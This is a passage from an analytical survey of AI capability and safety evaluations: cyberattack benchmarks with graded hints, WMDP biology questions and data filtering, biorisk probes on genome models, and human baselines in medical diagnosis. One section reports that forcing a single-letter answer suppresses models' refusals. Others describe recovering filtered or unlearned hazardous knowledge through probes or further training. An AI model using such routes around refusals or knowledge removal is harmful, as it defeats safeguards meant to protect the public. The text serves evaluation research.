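Level 0 comes closest to testing discovery, but its scoring can miss discoveries. The agent may look for any flaw, yet each task is built around one. If the agent finds a different flaw that is also present in the repaired version, its file crashes both versions and it scores zero, even though an attacker could use either flaw.

Wang and colleagues also had agents search for vulnerabilities without giving them a target. The agents received the latest code of 431 projects, and people checked the resulting crashes. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common. The model that scored 3.5% at Level 0 could still find new flaws in real software because finding any flaw in hundreds of programs is much easier than finding a particular flaw in one.

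GPT-5 led both in this search and at Level 1, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that Level 1 scores are a reliable guide to real ability. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for that. GPT-5's lead at Level 1 also depended on its reasoning setting. With minimal reasoning, it scored 7.7%, below GPT-4.1.

Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version of the test in a public collection of AI evaluations, addresses the scoring problem by separately counting files that also crash the repaired version. It labels them "New Vuln", which is usually but not always right. In the GLM-5.3 run, 149 final answers crashed both versions. Ding and Wu judged that 124 of them triggered a different flaw, 20 triggered the intended one, and 5 were unclear. A different flaw may also already be known.

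### Does the order of agents change?

The CyberGym paper reports results at all four levels for only one agent, so it can't show whether the ranking of agents changes with the level. *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark about flaws in how parts of a system communicate, compares five models at three levels in the same harness. Unlike CyberGym, it gives the most help at Level 1, where the agent gets an explanation of the flaw and step-by-step guidance. Level 2 omits the steps, and at Level 3 the agent has to explore the system without being told how the flaw works.

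| Model | Level 3 (least help) | Level 2 | Level 1 (most help) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.5% | 35.0% | 48.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 8.8% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 23.8% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.3% | 23.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8.8% | 21.3% | 26.3% |

Opus 4.8 is first at every level, but Kimi K3 falls from second with the most help to joint last with the least. The evidence for a ranking reversal is weak because the models differ by so few tasks. The percentages fit a test with 80 tasks, in which case Kimi would have solved seven at Level 3 and DeepSeek nine. The narrowing of the gaps is clearer, with the best and worst models 22.5 points apart with the most help and less than 4 points apart with the least. Most of the visible difference between these models is therefore in how well they use guidance.

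*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) shows a larger reversal. In one condition, the agent receives a file that crashes the program and the crash report, and has to repair the flaw. In the other, it has to find, trigger and repair a flaw. The last column counts only cases where the agent's repair also stopped the crash recorded in the benchmark.

| Model and harness | Repairs the flaw, given the crash | Triggers a crash unaided | Finds and repairs the recorded flaw |
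| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 82.3% | 24.9% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 77.6% | 29.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 77.4% | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 68.9% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% | 6.5% |

GPT-5.2-Codex is last by about 10 points on the repair test, which supplies the crash, and narrowly first on the attack test, where it must cause one. The tests differ in task as well as input, so the ranks don't isolate the effect of supplying the crash. The harness also matters, since Sonnet 4.5 triggered nearly twice as many crashes in Claude Code as in OpenHands.

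The table also shows how much a discovery score depends on what counts as a discovery. Opus 4.5 triggered some crash in about a quarter of the tasks, but found and repaired the recorded flaw in only 7.6%. Failed repairs explain part of that drop. But in the 19.2% of tasks where it repaired the crash it had triggered and kept the program's tests passing, only about two in five repairs also fixed the recorded flaw.

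### Hints in a simulated attack

CyberGym's agents attack one program whose code they can read. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on running systems instead. Its web track has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 applications. Its network track has eight simulated company networks, in which the agent starts from an exposed machine and tries to take over others. Each track has three levels.

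| Track | Level 0 | Level 1 adds | Level 2 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web | The application's address | Which pages are vulnerable | The type of each flaw |
| Network | The address of the entry point | A map of the network | Specific known weaknesses and other hints |

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, did best of the six agents at Level 0. Its average success rate rose from 16.1% at Level 0 to 33.0% at Level 2 on the web track, and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the network track. It still ranked first on the network track with the Level 2 hints.

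The most useful hint differed between the tracks. On the web track, most agents gained a lot, up to 22 points, from being told which pages were vulnerable, and less from being told the type of flaw. Their main difficulty had been finding the right page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page, but only 11% of those six steps away. On the network track, a map helped several agents only a little, and being told about specific weaknesses helped more. An agent with a map still has to work out which machines are worth attacking and how to get from one to the next.

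Repeated attempts can raise a score by much of what a hint would add. The averages above treat each attempt separately. If a task counts as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, GPT-5.5's Level 0 score is 28.2% on the web track and 43.9% on the network track, close to its Level 2 averages. An evaluator who allows only one unaided attempt may therefore underestimate an attacker who has no inside information but can try repeatedly.

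The web track's main score counts only the 110 listed vulnerabilities, so, like CyberGym's Level 0, it misses any others a model finds. During the tests, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. Liu and colleagues report this flaw separately, and it didn't count toward the model's score.

### One number mistaken for another

These scores are easy to misquote because headlines rarely include what information the agent was given. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) titles its table of CyberGym Level 1 results "Vulnerability discovery performance". The researchers took care to stop the agent from looking up known vulnerabilities online. But at Level 1 the agent is given a description of the flaw, so the table mainly shows how well agents reproduce flaws that someone else found.

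The same mistake can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is.

| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3: 85.3% at CyberGym Level 1 | It can make a crashing file for most described flaws | It finds 85% of the flaws in a program |
| GPT-4.1: 3.5% at CyberGym Level 0 | It seldom hits one particular flaw unaided | It can't find new flaws |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 82.3% at repair, given the crash | It can repair most flaws that somebody has already triggered | It finds and repairs 82% of flaws |

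Which of the three cyber scores matters most depends on the reader's concern. A company that receives bug reports faster than it can check them would care about the first, while somebody worried about attacks on unexamined software would need a Level 0 test or an open search.

depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the industry should move on to tests that begin with finding an unknown flaw. In the company's view, the difference between 90% and 95% at Level 1 may owe more to tuning for the benchmark than to better security skills. depthfirst is a vendor with its own interest in how people compare such products, but its complaint about inconsistent task materials has independent support.

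### Were the hints correct?

All these comparisons assume that the supplied information is correct. Ding and Wu checked this for all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. They treated the flaw behind each task's recorded crash as the intended one, then checked whether the description, the repair and the two versions of the program matched it. An AI model assessed every task twice, and experts settled the 107 cases where its assessments differed. Reviewers rechecked 90 of the other tasks without seeing the labels, and corrected two.

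Inconsistencies were found in 338 tasks, or 22.4%. In the largest group, the "repaired" version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so an agent can do what the description says and still fail. In the next largest group, the description and the repair both concern a different flaw from the one that caused the recorded crash.

Ding and Wu also examined GLM-5.3's answers to see which flaw each one had triggered.

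| Task materials | Tasks | Passed | Passed with the intended flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Matching flaw remains after the repair | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| Description and repair concern another flaw | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Other inconsistencies | 23 | 73.9% | 60.9% |
| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

A file can pass by triggering the wrong flaw, because the two versions of the program may differ by several fixes. In one task involving a font-handling program, GLM-5.3's file crashed a different part of the code from the intended one, but it passed because the programmers had also fixed that part.

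In the third row, the description points to one flaw and the recorded crash to another, which resembles an accidental evidence conflict. Of the 70 answers that passed in this group, 28 (40%) triggered something other than the intended flaw, compared with 39 of 1,052 (3.7%) where the materials agreed. The agents may have followed the description, but Ding and Wu didn't trace how GLM-5.3 reached these answers. The groups may also differ in difficulty.

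The corrected total of 78.8% is less certain than the original 85.3% because it depends on an automatic comparison of crash reports and an AI model's judgment of the rest, and no person has independently checked either. It also covers a single run of one model. The lower figure is a more accurate measure of reproducing a specified flaw, but it isn't necessarily the better number, because a file that crashes the program through another flaw still demonstrates an ability that an attacker could use.

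Wrong descriptions also complicate comparisons between levels. From Level 2 onward, the agent sees the crash report and can notice that the description doesn't match it. Some of the improvement over Level 1 may therefore come from correcting a bad hint rather than from the extra detail. Separating the two effects would require comparing the levels only on tasks whose descriptions match the crash report.

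## Do tests of dangerous biological knowledge measure that knowledge?

CyberGym's standard test gives the agent a description of the flaw. A multiple-choice question reveals even more, because the right answer is always among the options. This particularly affects biology, where one of the most common tests of dangerous knowledge is multiple-choice.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The biology questions cover topics such as laboratory techniques and how viruses work. The test is called a "proxy" because its makers chose facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones.

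Developers use WMDP in risk assessments. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, gives biology scores between 78.1% and 86.4% for four models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry questions but notes that they don't test whether a model would give harmful help in a conversation or could combine its knowledge in a longer task. Researchers also use WMDP to check whether a safeguard has removed knowledge from a model. Both uses depend on the assumption that a model has the relevant knowledge if it picks the right letter.

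### Answering without the question

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the four answer options for WMDP's biology questions without the questions themselves. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Memorization is unlikely to explain the highest score, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP's release.

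All three models correctly answered the same 405 questions (32% of the total). How surprising this is depends on what we assume about the models.

| Assumption | Questions all three get right |
| --- | --- |
| Each guesses at random | 20 |
| Each has its real accuracy, with successes independent | 179 |
| All know the same answers and guess the rest at random | about 472 |
| Actual result | 405 |

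The first figure is 1,273 × (1/4)³. It shows that luck can't explain the overlap, but the comparison is weak because we already know each model beat chance. The second figure is calculated from the three models' real accuracies instead of 1/4, and the actual overlap is still more than twice as high.

Independence was never realistic, though. The three models learned from much of the same public text, so they tend to learn the same facts and habits. The questions also vary in how much their options reveal the right answer, and a clue such as a conspicuously long right answer is available to every model. The third assumption is the extreme case of this similarity between models, and the actual result is much closer to that case than to independence.

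O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving a set of 868 that they called WMDP-Bio Robust. By their figures, the three models would score 34%, 29% and 27% on this set if shown only the answer options, so the options reveal little to those models. Another model might still find cues that these three missed.

Their rule removes a question only if all three models answer it correctly, so it is also less strict than B-Clean, which deletes an image question if any one model does. If three models guessed at random on a sound four-option test, their rule would remove less than 2% of the questions, while B-Clean's would remove more than half.

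### Did filtering the training data work?

The robust questions were part of a larger experiment. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data would keep the models from learning about it. A strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. A weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it kept documents that a second check classified as harmless.

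| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The strong filter lowered the score by 24 percentage points on the shortcut questions but by only 8.5 on the robust ones. Much of that difference arises because the unfiltered model already scored closer to chance on the robust questions. Once the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted, the filter removed 50% of the remaining score on the shortcut questions and 47% on the robust ones. The claim that it removed about half of what the test measures therefore holds for both sets.

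The choice between filters depends more on which questions are counted. Across all questions, the strong filter looks slightly better at removing knowledge, but its advantage comes entirely from the shortcut questions. On the robust questions, the weak filter is ahead by 0.8 points, or about seven questions, which is too few to count as a real reversal. The strong filter also discards nearly twice as many documents as the weak one in the final stage of training, so a developer who trusted only the robust questions would have no reason to choose it.

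Both filtered models also score below 46%, the score from always picking the longest option. A filtered model could therefore improve its score by learning to do this, without learning any biology.

### Are the shortcut questions really flawed?

A model that knows biology may answer "shortcut questions" by recognizing the one true statement among four, although the name implies that only a trick would work. One of the 405 is about what a certain enzyme does in influenza viruses. The right option is that it copies the virus's genetic material, which is in any virology textbook, and a wrong one is that it inserts this material into the host's genome. Somebody who had taken a virology course could choose correctly without seeing the question. The right option is also the longest, so somebody who always picks the longest option would choose correctly too.

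In the choices-only tests by Balepur and colleagues, the models' reasoning relied on shallow cues more often when they failed than when they succeeded. Those tests didn't include WMDP, but there is little reason to expect models to ignore their knowledge when answering its questions.

The filtering experiment provides better evidence. Using the strong filter to remove biology documents from the training data lowered the model's score on the 405 questions by 24 points. The drop should have been small if the unfiltered model had succeeded through a habit like choosing the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they were less practiced at multiple-choice tests. Extra practice raised the robust score by about 2 points for both the unfiltered model and one with the weak filter, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap between them.

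The unfiltered model must therefore have used something it learned from those documents, though perhaps not the facts themselves. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false documents about the same topics. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false documents shouldn't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that exposure to the vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

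Models probably answer the 405 questions using both real knowledge and test-taking tricks, so deleting the questions removes some evidence of each. In a safety test, that could make a model look more ignorant than it is. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models the answer options without the questions would help measure how much each contributes, because filtering should remove the ability to recognize true statements but not a preference for long answers.

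*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a more selective way to find bad questions. Three strong models see only the options, choose an answer and guess the original question. Another model then judges whether the guess matches. If it does, a correct answer is less worrying. This method still doesn't account for a model that recognizes a true statement without working out the question.

Balepur and colleagues suggest rewriting the options to remove shallow cues. In WMDP, an editor could shorten the right answers or lengthen the wrong ones. Each question would still test the same fact and could stay in the benchmark.

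The shortcuts matter less for models with very high scores. In the Code World Model report, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the full biology test. Even if it got all 405 shortcut questions right, it must have answered at least 80% of the robust ones correctly. Shortcuts cause the most trouble for mid-range scores, where researchers testing a safeguard usually have to decide how much knowledge is left.

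### Hiding the options

Another remedy is to hide the options from the model. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 1,076 of the biology questions, leaving out those that make no sense without the options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer. They gave the model only the question and measured the probability it assigned to each of the four answers separately, corrected for length. They counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

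The filtered models scored no better than chance on this version, although they beat chance by about 9 or 10 points on the robust multiple-choice questions. The test without options is also harder, because the model can't compare the answers with one another and may give a low probability to a true answer with unusual wording. The chance-level score alone therefore doesn't show that the filter removed the knowledge completely.

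The question format also affected which safeguard looked better. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of a dangerous topic. Circuit breaking kept scores slightly lower when the questions included answer options, and filtering kept them slightly lower when they didn't.

One possible reason is that recognizing an answer and producing it are different abilities. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried to remove facts from a model by training it to make the right answer less likely. The model largely stopped producing the answer but could still pick it from a list. They consider recognition much less harmful, which seems right, because a person who can supply the options already has the answer among them.

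Neither format tests what a filtered model can do with a document to read. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well with the summary, so a low score without it means only that the model hasn't stored the information. The researchers add that somebody who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, so this ability may not add much risk.

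### Asking for a letter

A person who wanted dangerous information would ask for an explanation, not the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of request in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They removed the answer options from the WMDP questions and reworded some questions so that they made sense without them. They asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each question repeatedly and counted how often the models refused to answer.

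The models refused a substantial share of these open questions, and Llama refused far more often than Qwen. When they had to reply with a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused more than half the time in the open version. They also picked the right letter about as often on questions they usually refused in the open version as on questions they never refused. A WMDP score therefore gives almost no indication of whether a model would share what it knows.

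A test of knowledge works better when the model doesn't refuse, because counting refusals as wrong answers would make the score understate what the model knows. The Code World Model report mentions refusals from only one of its four models, on 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones. The score doesn't measure safe behavior, so a high score doesn't show that a model would help somebody do harm, nor does a low one show that its refusals work.

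Epifantsev and colleagues also looked inside the models. When Llama had to answer with a letter, its choice formed in the middle layers, and the refusal that normally builds up over many layers did not appear. For questions that Llama usually refused in their open-ended version, they then switched off ten of the components that promote answering with a letter. The average probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten other components had almost no effect.

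This suggests that choosing a letter suppresses refusal in Llama, but a rise to 0.05 leaves most of the difference unexplained. The evidence from Qwen is weaker, partly because it refused few questions. Larger models may also behave differently.

### Changing the order of the options

A model that knows the answer to a question should choose it whatever the order of the options. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, tested this on JEV, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a single step instead of writing text. They asked each biology and cybersecurity question four times, moving every option along by one place each time.

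| | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the original order | 85.2% | 63.4% |
| Range of accuracy over the four orders | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Questions with a changed answer | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| Questions with a changed answer when nothing moved | 2.4% | 9.2% |

Total accuracy barely moved, yet more than a third of the cybersecurity answers changed. As with BioReason and its shuffled DNA, about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The control in the last row shows that JEV doesn't always give the same answer to an identical question, which accounts for about a quarter of the changes. Most of the rest come from the order of the options.

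By these figures, JEV gave the right answer in all four orders on only about 49% of the cybersecurity questions. An evaluator who wants to know which facts a model reliably knows should use that number rather than 63%. Answers to the biology questions were much more stable, so option order is a smaller problem there.

A changed answer isn't necessarily a guess. On WMDP-Cyber, JEV's original answer was wrong for 62.5% of the questions whose answers changed and for 21.3% of the others. But Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares show that their method of measuring stability would produce an even larger gap by itself, so the comparison is weak evidence about why JEV made mistakes. JEV is also only one model, and an unusual one.

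JEV scored 80.1% on the study's WMDP-Bio-Robust, a set of 811 questions. Because these questions are paraphrased, the score isn't comparable with scores on O'Brien and colleagues' similarly named set of 868.

### Long answers in the cybersecurity questions

Sondej and Yang found signs that an option's length can reveal the correct answer in WMDP-Cyber too. After removing facts from a model, they trained it on other facts to test how well the removal lasted. They suspected that some scores recovered because the questions were easy to guess. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the other 7.

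Those percentages represent 11 questions and 1 question. If length were unrelated to recovery, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time. The result is a reason to check the whole test for this cue, but it doesn't show that length caused the recovery.

One of their examples shows a limit of the choices-only test. The question asks what the "max_len" setting does in a program that looks for software bugs, and the answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Anyone can work this out from the setting's name, but the name appears in the question, so a model that saw only the options wouldn't have that clue. A test of one part of the input can miss a shortcut that depends on two parts, as with the code words that Feng and colleagues split between two sentences.

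### Testing models that read genomes

Models of biological sequences also raise these concerns, but they can't answer multiple-choice questions, so evaluators have to test their biological knowledge in other ways. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests for this, called BioRiskEval, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*.

BioRiskEval mainly tests Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of organisms across the tree of life. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the training data to make the model less useful for harm. BioRiskEval tests in three ways how well this exclusion worked.

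| Part | Data | What the model has to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence modeling | About 10 million sequences from viruses found in humans | The next letter of the sequence |
| Mutation effects | 16 deep mutational scans with 156,178 variants | How the variants rank in laboratory measurements |
| Virulence | 369 records for influenza A viruses | How lethal each virus is in mice |

The first part uses *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the letters that come next. A model that gave DNA's four letters equal probabilities would have a perplexity of 4. Further training on some viruses also lowered Evo 2's perplexity on closely related species it had not been trained on. The effect was smaller or absent for more distant relatives. This shows that what a model learns about one virus can carry over to its relatives, but predicting the next letter is very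 different from knowing what a sequence does.

The scores for the other two parts are correlations between predictions and measurements. The mutation scores are average absolute Spearman correlations, as on ViroGym. The LLaMA figures are calculated from the percentage differences that Wei and colleagues report.

| Method | Mutation effects | Virulence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evo 2's output probabilities | 0.034 | Not tested |
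| The same after further training | 0.164 | Not tested |
| Linear probe on Evo 2 | 0.159 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe on LLaMA, a text model | about 0.10 | about 0.26 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 may hold useful information about these viruses in its internal representations, even though its developers left them out of its training data. The model's output probabilities were almost useless for ranking mutations, which made this filter look effective. However, a probe on the unchanged model did nearly as well as the output probabilities did after further training. Further training also made little difference to the probes' scores.

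The experiment shows at least that a poor output score doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. It is less clear what the probes found, because a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. That limit matters less here, since a person could use the probe's predictions directly.

### How useful are weak correlations?

A correlation of 0.159 is very weak. If the measurements and predictions follow a bell curve, the probe would order about 55 of every 100 pairs of variants correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The virulence correlation of 0.46 corresponds to about 65 pairs in 100, and the text model's correlation to about 58.

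The virulence result is also based on little data. The probe learned from 37 examples and made predictions for 332 others, all of them influenza A. The score of 0.46 is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the model's best layer, though Wei and colleagues chose the text model's score in the same way.

They call the mutation correlations modest and say that their findings don't show a real-world threat. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that predicting a biological property, generating a long sequence and producing a hazardous organism are separate achievements. Success at predicting a property is weak evidence about the ability to produce a hazardous organism.

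A weak predictor can still help a researcher whose laboratory tests are expensive, and later models may hold more information. The practical argument therefore supports a modest estimate of the present danger, but it doesn't show that the filter worked.

Wei and colleagues' comparison with an unfiltered model doesn't show much either. They found that the probe did about as well as ESM-2, whose training data included viral proteins. But ESM-2 predicts the effects of viral mutations poorly, as its ViroGym score showed, so a filtered model can match it without knowing much about viruses.

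A better comparison uses two models that differ only in whether they were trained on viral data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such pairs at five sizes, using the design of ESM-2. In the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged. At the three smallest sizes, leaving them out had no clear effect on mutation scores.

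So filtering does remove some ability to make predictions about viral proteins, at least from larger protein models, but not all of it. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones, which had never trained on a viral protein. Some of what a model learns from other organisms evidently applies to viruses, which supports a mild version of Wei and colleagues' claim.

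Maiwald and colleagues also trained probes on the models' representations to predict which parts of a protein touch each other. In the three largest models, filtering lowered the probes' precision on viral proteins by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The representations had therefore lost information as well, which a test of output probabilities alone wouldn't have shown. The researchers also found that further training can reverse the losses in mutation prediction, so a low score for the released model doesn't necessarily apply to later versions.

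The effect of filtering varied greatly between viruses. Most of the loss in mutation prediction came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On nine scans from the influenza family, filtering lowered the correlation by only 0.018. Half of BioRiskEval's 16 mutation scans are from influenza, as is all of its virulence data. If the same holds for Evo 2, a filtered and an unfiltered model would score about the same on much of BioRiskEval, and that similarity would be weak evidence about whether filtering works in general.

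### Could simple features explain the probes?

A probe on Evo 2 may succeed because the model's representations record simple facts about a sequence, such as how often each letter or short string appears. A person could count these without an AI model. Related viruses tend to have similar sequences and may also be similarly lethal, so a probe could predict lethality by identifying the virus's group. The drug-binding models that recognized protein families had the same advantage.

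LLaMA, the text model Wei and colleagues tested, is a partial control for this. A probe on it reached about 65% of Evo 2's correlation on mutations and 56% on virulence. Much of the signal must therefore be available to a model with no special knowledge of genomes. But LLaMA may be bad at representing simple counts, so a probe trained directly on the counts could do better. BioRiskEval doesn't include that baseline.

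Wei and colleagues address the similar objection that differences between parts of the genome can inflate scores in tests that sort mutations into harmful and harmless. They reply that this doesn't directly apply to their virulence test, because it predicts a continuous measure over whole genomes. Their reply doesn't resolve the problem of related viruses, because a continuous measure can differ between groups of viruses just as a yes-or-no label can.

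On other tasks, simple counts have been hard to beat. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) compared five DNA models with counts of every six-letter string in the sequence. The counts beat the representations of a small version of Evo 2 on 52 of 57 classification tasks, and adding those representations to the counts improved the results on only 8. Another model, NTv3, did add information on 46 of the 57, so not all DNA models have this problem.

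None of those tasks concerned virulence. Civale and colleagues also used only the final layer of the small Evo 2, while Wei and colleagues searched all the layers of a larger version and found that the last few performed poorly. The result from Civale and colleagues shows why BioRiskEval needs a count-based baseline, but we can't infer from it how well that baseline would score.

Other probes have found information beyond simple features. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, trained a probe to detect genes that help bacteria cause disease. They paired nearly all of these genes with an ordinary gene from the same species, of similar length and with a similar share of the letters G and C. On species held out of training, the probe ranked a disease-related gene above an ordinary one 83% of the time. Length and the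 share of G and C can't explain much of that result, though patterns in short strings of letters might. Evo 2's training data included bacteria, so the study doesn't test the effect of filtering training data.

Bigot and colleagues also controlled for simple features when they trained probes to tell human-virus proteins from cellular proteins. The probes were almost perfect and beat baselines that used a protein's length, its amino acids or its pairs of neighboring amino acids, so these models represent more about viral proteins than those simple counts. But recognizing that a protein comes from a virus is much easier than predicting how dangerous the virus is.

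The claim that Evo 2 still encodes hidden information about virulence is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers could keep whole groups of related viruses out of the probes' training data and compare probes that use the filtered model, a matching unfiltered model, or short-string counts alone. If the counts did as well as the filtered model, the 0.46 would mostly reflect information anyone can read from the sequence. If the filtered model did clearly better than the counts and about as well as the unfiltered model, the filter would have failed to remove the information it was meant to remove.

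## Do people and models get the same information in comparisons?

A score on WMDP or BioRiskEval means little to someone assessing risk unless they know how well people do without the model. Evaluators therefore often report a *human baseline*, which is people's score on the same test. The people taking the test have an input condition too, which covers the books and websites they may use, how long they have, and whether they can ask questions or consult a colleague.

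On the invented pump benchmark, method B names the right part 75% of the time using the inspector's note and the recording. An experienced technician who sees only the note might score 50%, but the same technician might score 90% when standing next to the pump with the manual open and a colleague on the phone. Both are valid human baselines, so whether B outperforms the technician depends on which one is used.

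People and models also had different information in some of the earlier comparisons. The radiologists who lost to a text-only model on ReXVQA had not practiced on its question bank, and the people who played ARC-AGI-3 could remember their own reasoning.

### Physicians without their books

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), compared an AI system with physicians on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most medical benchmarks present a whole case at once, often with answer options, but in this study the physician or model starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask questions and order tests. A separate language model with the full case file reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that isn't in the file, it makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would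 hint that they were on the wrong track.

The AI system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five physicians with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses or looking for evidence against them. Using OpenAI's o3, the system got between 79.9% and 85.5% of the cases right, depending on its settings. The 21 human physicians averaged 19.9%.

The physicians had the same opening summary as the models and could order as many tests as they liked, but they couldn't use search engines, language models or any other outside resource. Nori and colleagues wanted to stop them from finding the published cases online or reading AI-written search summaries. Those are good reasons, but the researchers acknowledge that the ban also removed resources physicians normally use. It probably hurt the physicians more than it would hurt a model, because physicians are used to looking things up and a model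 has absorbed a lot of medical text in training.

The physicians also worked under other unusual conditions. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

Everyone had equal access to the case file, but those who ordered more tests learned more. Their costs roughly show how much each one asked for.

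| | Accuracy | Cost of visits and tests per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 spent more than twice as much as the physicians, so part of its lead may have come from extra test results. That can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-4o and the low-cost MAI-DxO spent less than the physicians and still did much better. Choosing the right question can also matter more than spending money. One patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. MAI-DxO asked about this directly and made the correct diagnosis for $795, while o3 ordered a brain scan, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

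### What the references were worth

In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study, which also tested physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results with and without these resources. The table compares them with the results in the 2025 preprint.

| Version | Outside references | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Gap |
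| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Not allowed | 19.9% | 79.9–85.5% | 60–66 points |
| 2026 | Not allowed | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| 2026 | Allowed | 36% | 83% | 47 points |

The references raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 points, or nearly two-thirds, but closed only about 23% of the gap with the AI. They had a larger effect on the headline comparison. The 2025 preprint described the AI as four times as accurate as the physicians, whereas Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reported that it was more than twice as accurate. The AI had hardly changed, and most of the difference came from restoring the physicians' access to references.

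The 14-point difference may overstate the value of ordinary references if some physicians found the published cases online, a risk that was the original reason for the ban. It could also partly reflect differences between the physicians in the two conditions. But physicians' scores without references were close in 2025 and 2026, so the other changes to the study probably had little effect on them.

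In the 2025 version, the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems' scores covered all 304. This mismatch didn't create the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on those 56.

The 2026 version also added more typical cases from an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. That 33-point gap is 14 points smaller than the gap on the hard cases when physicians had references. Easier cases therefore narrowed the gap at least as much as access to references did.

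MAI-DxO stayed ahead throughout. The references would have had to raise the human score by more than 61 points to reverse the order on the hard cases. Giving people poor inputs can greatly exaggerate a model's lead even when the model would lead anyway, and that seems to have happened here.

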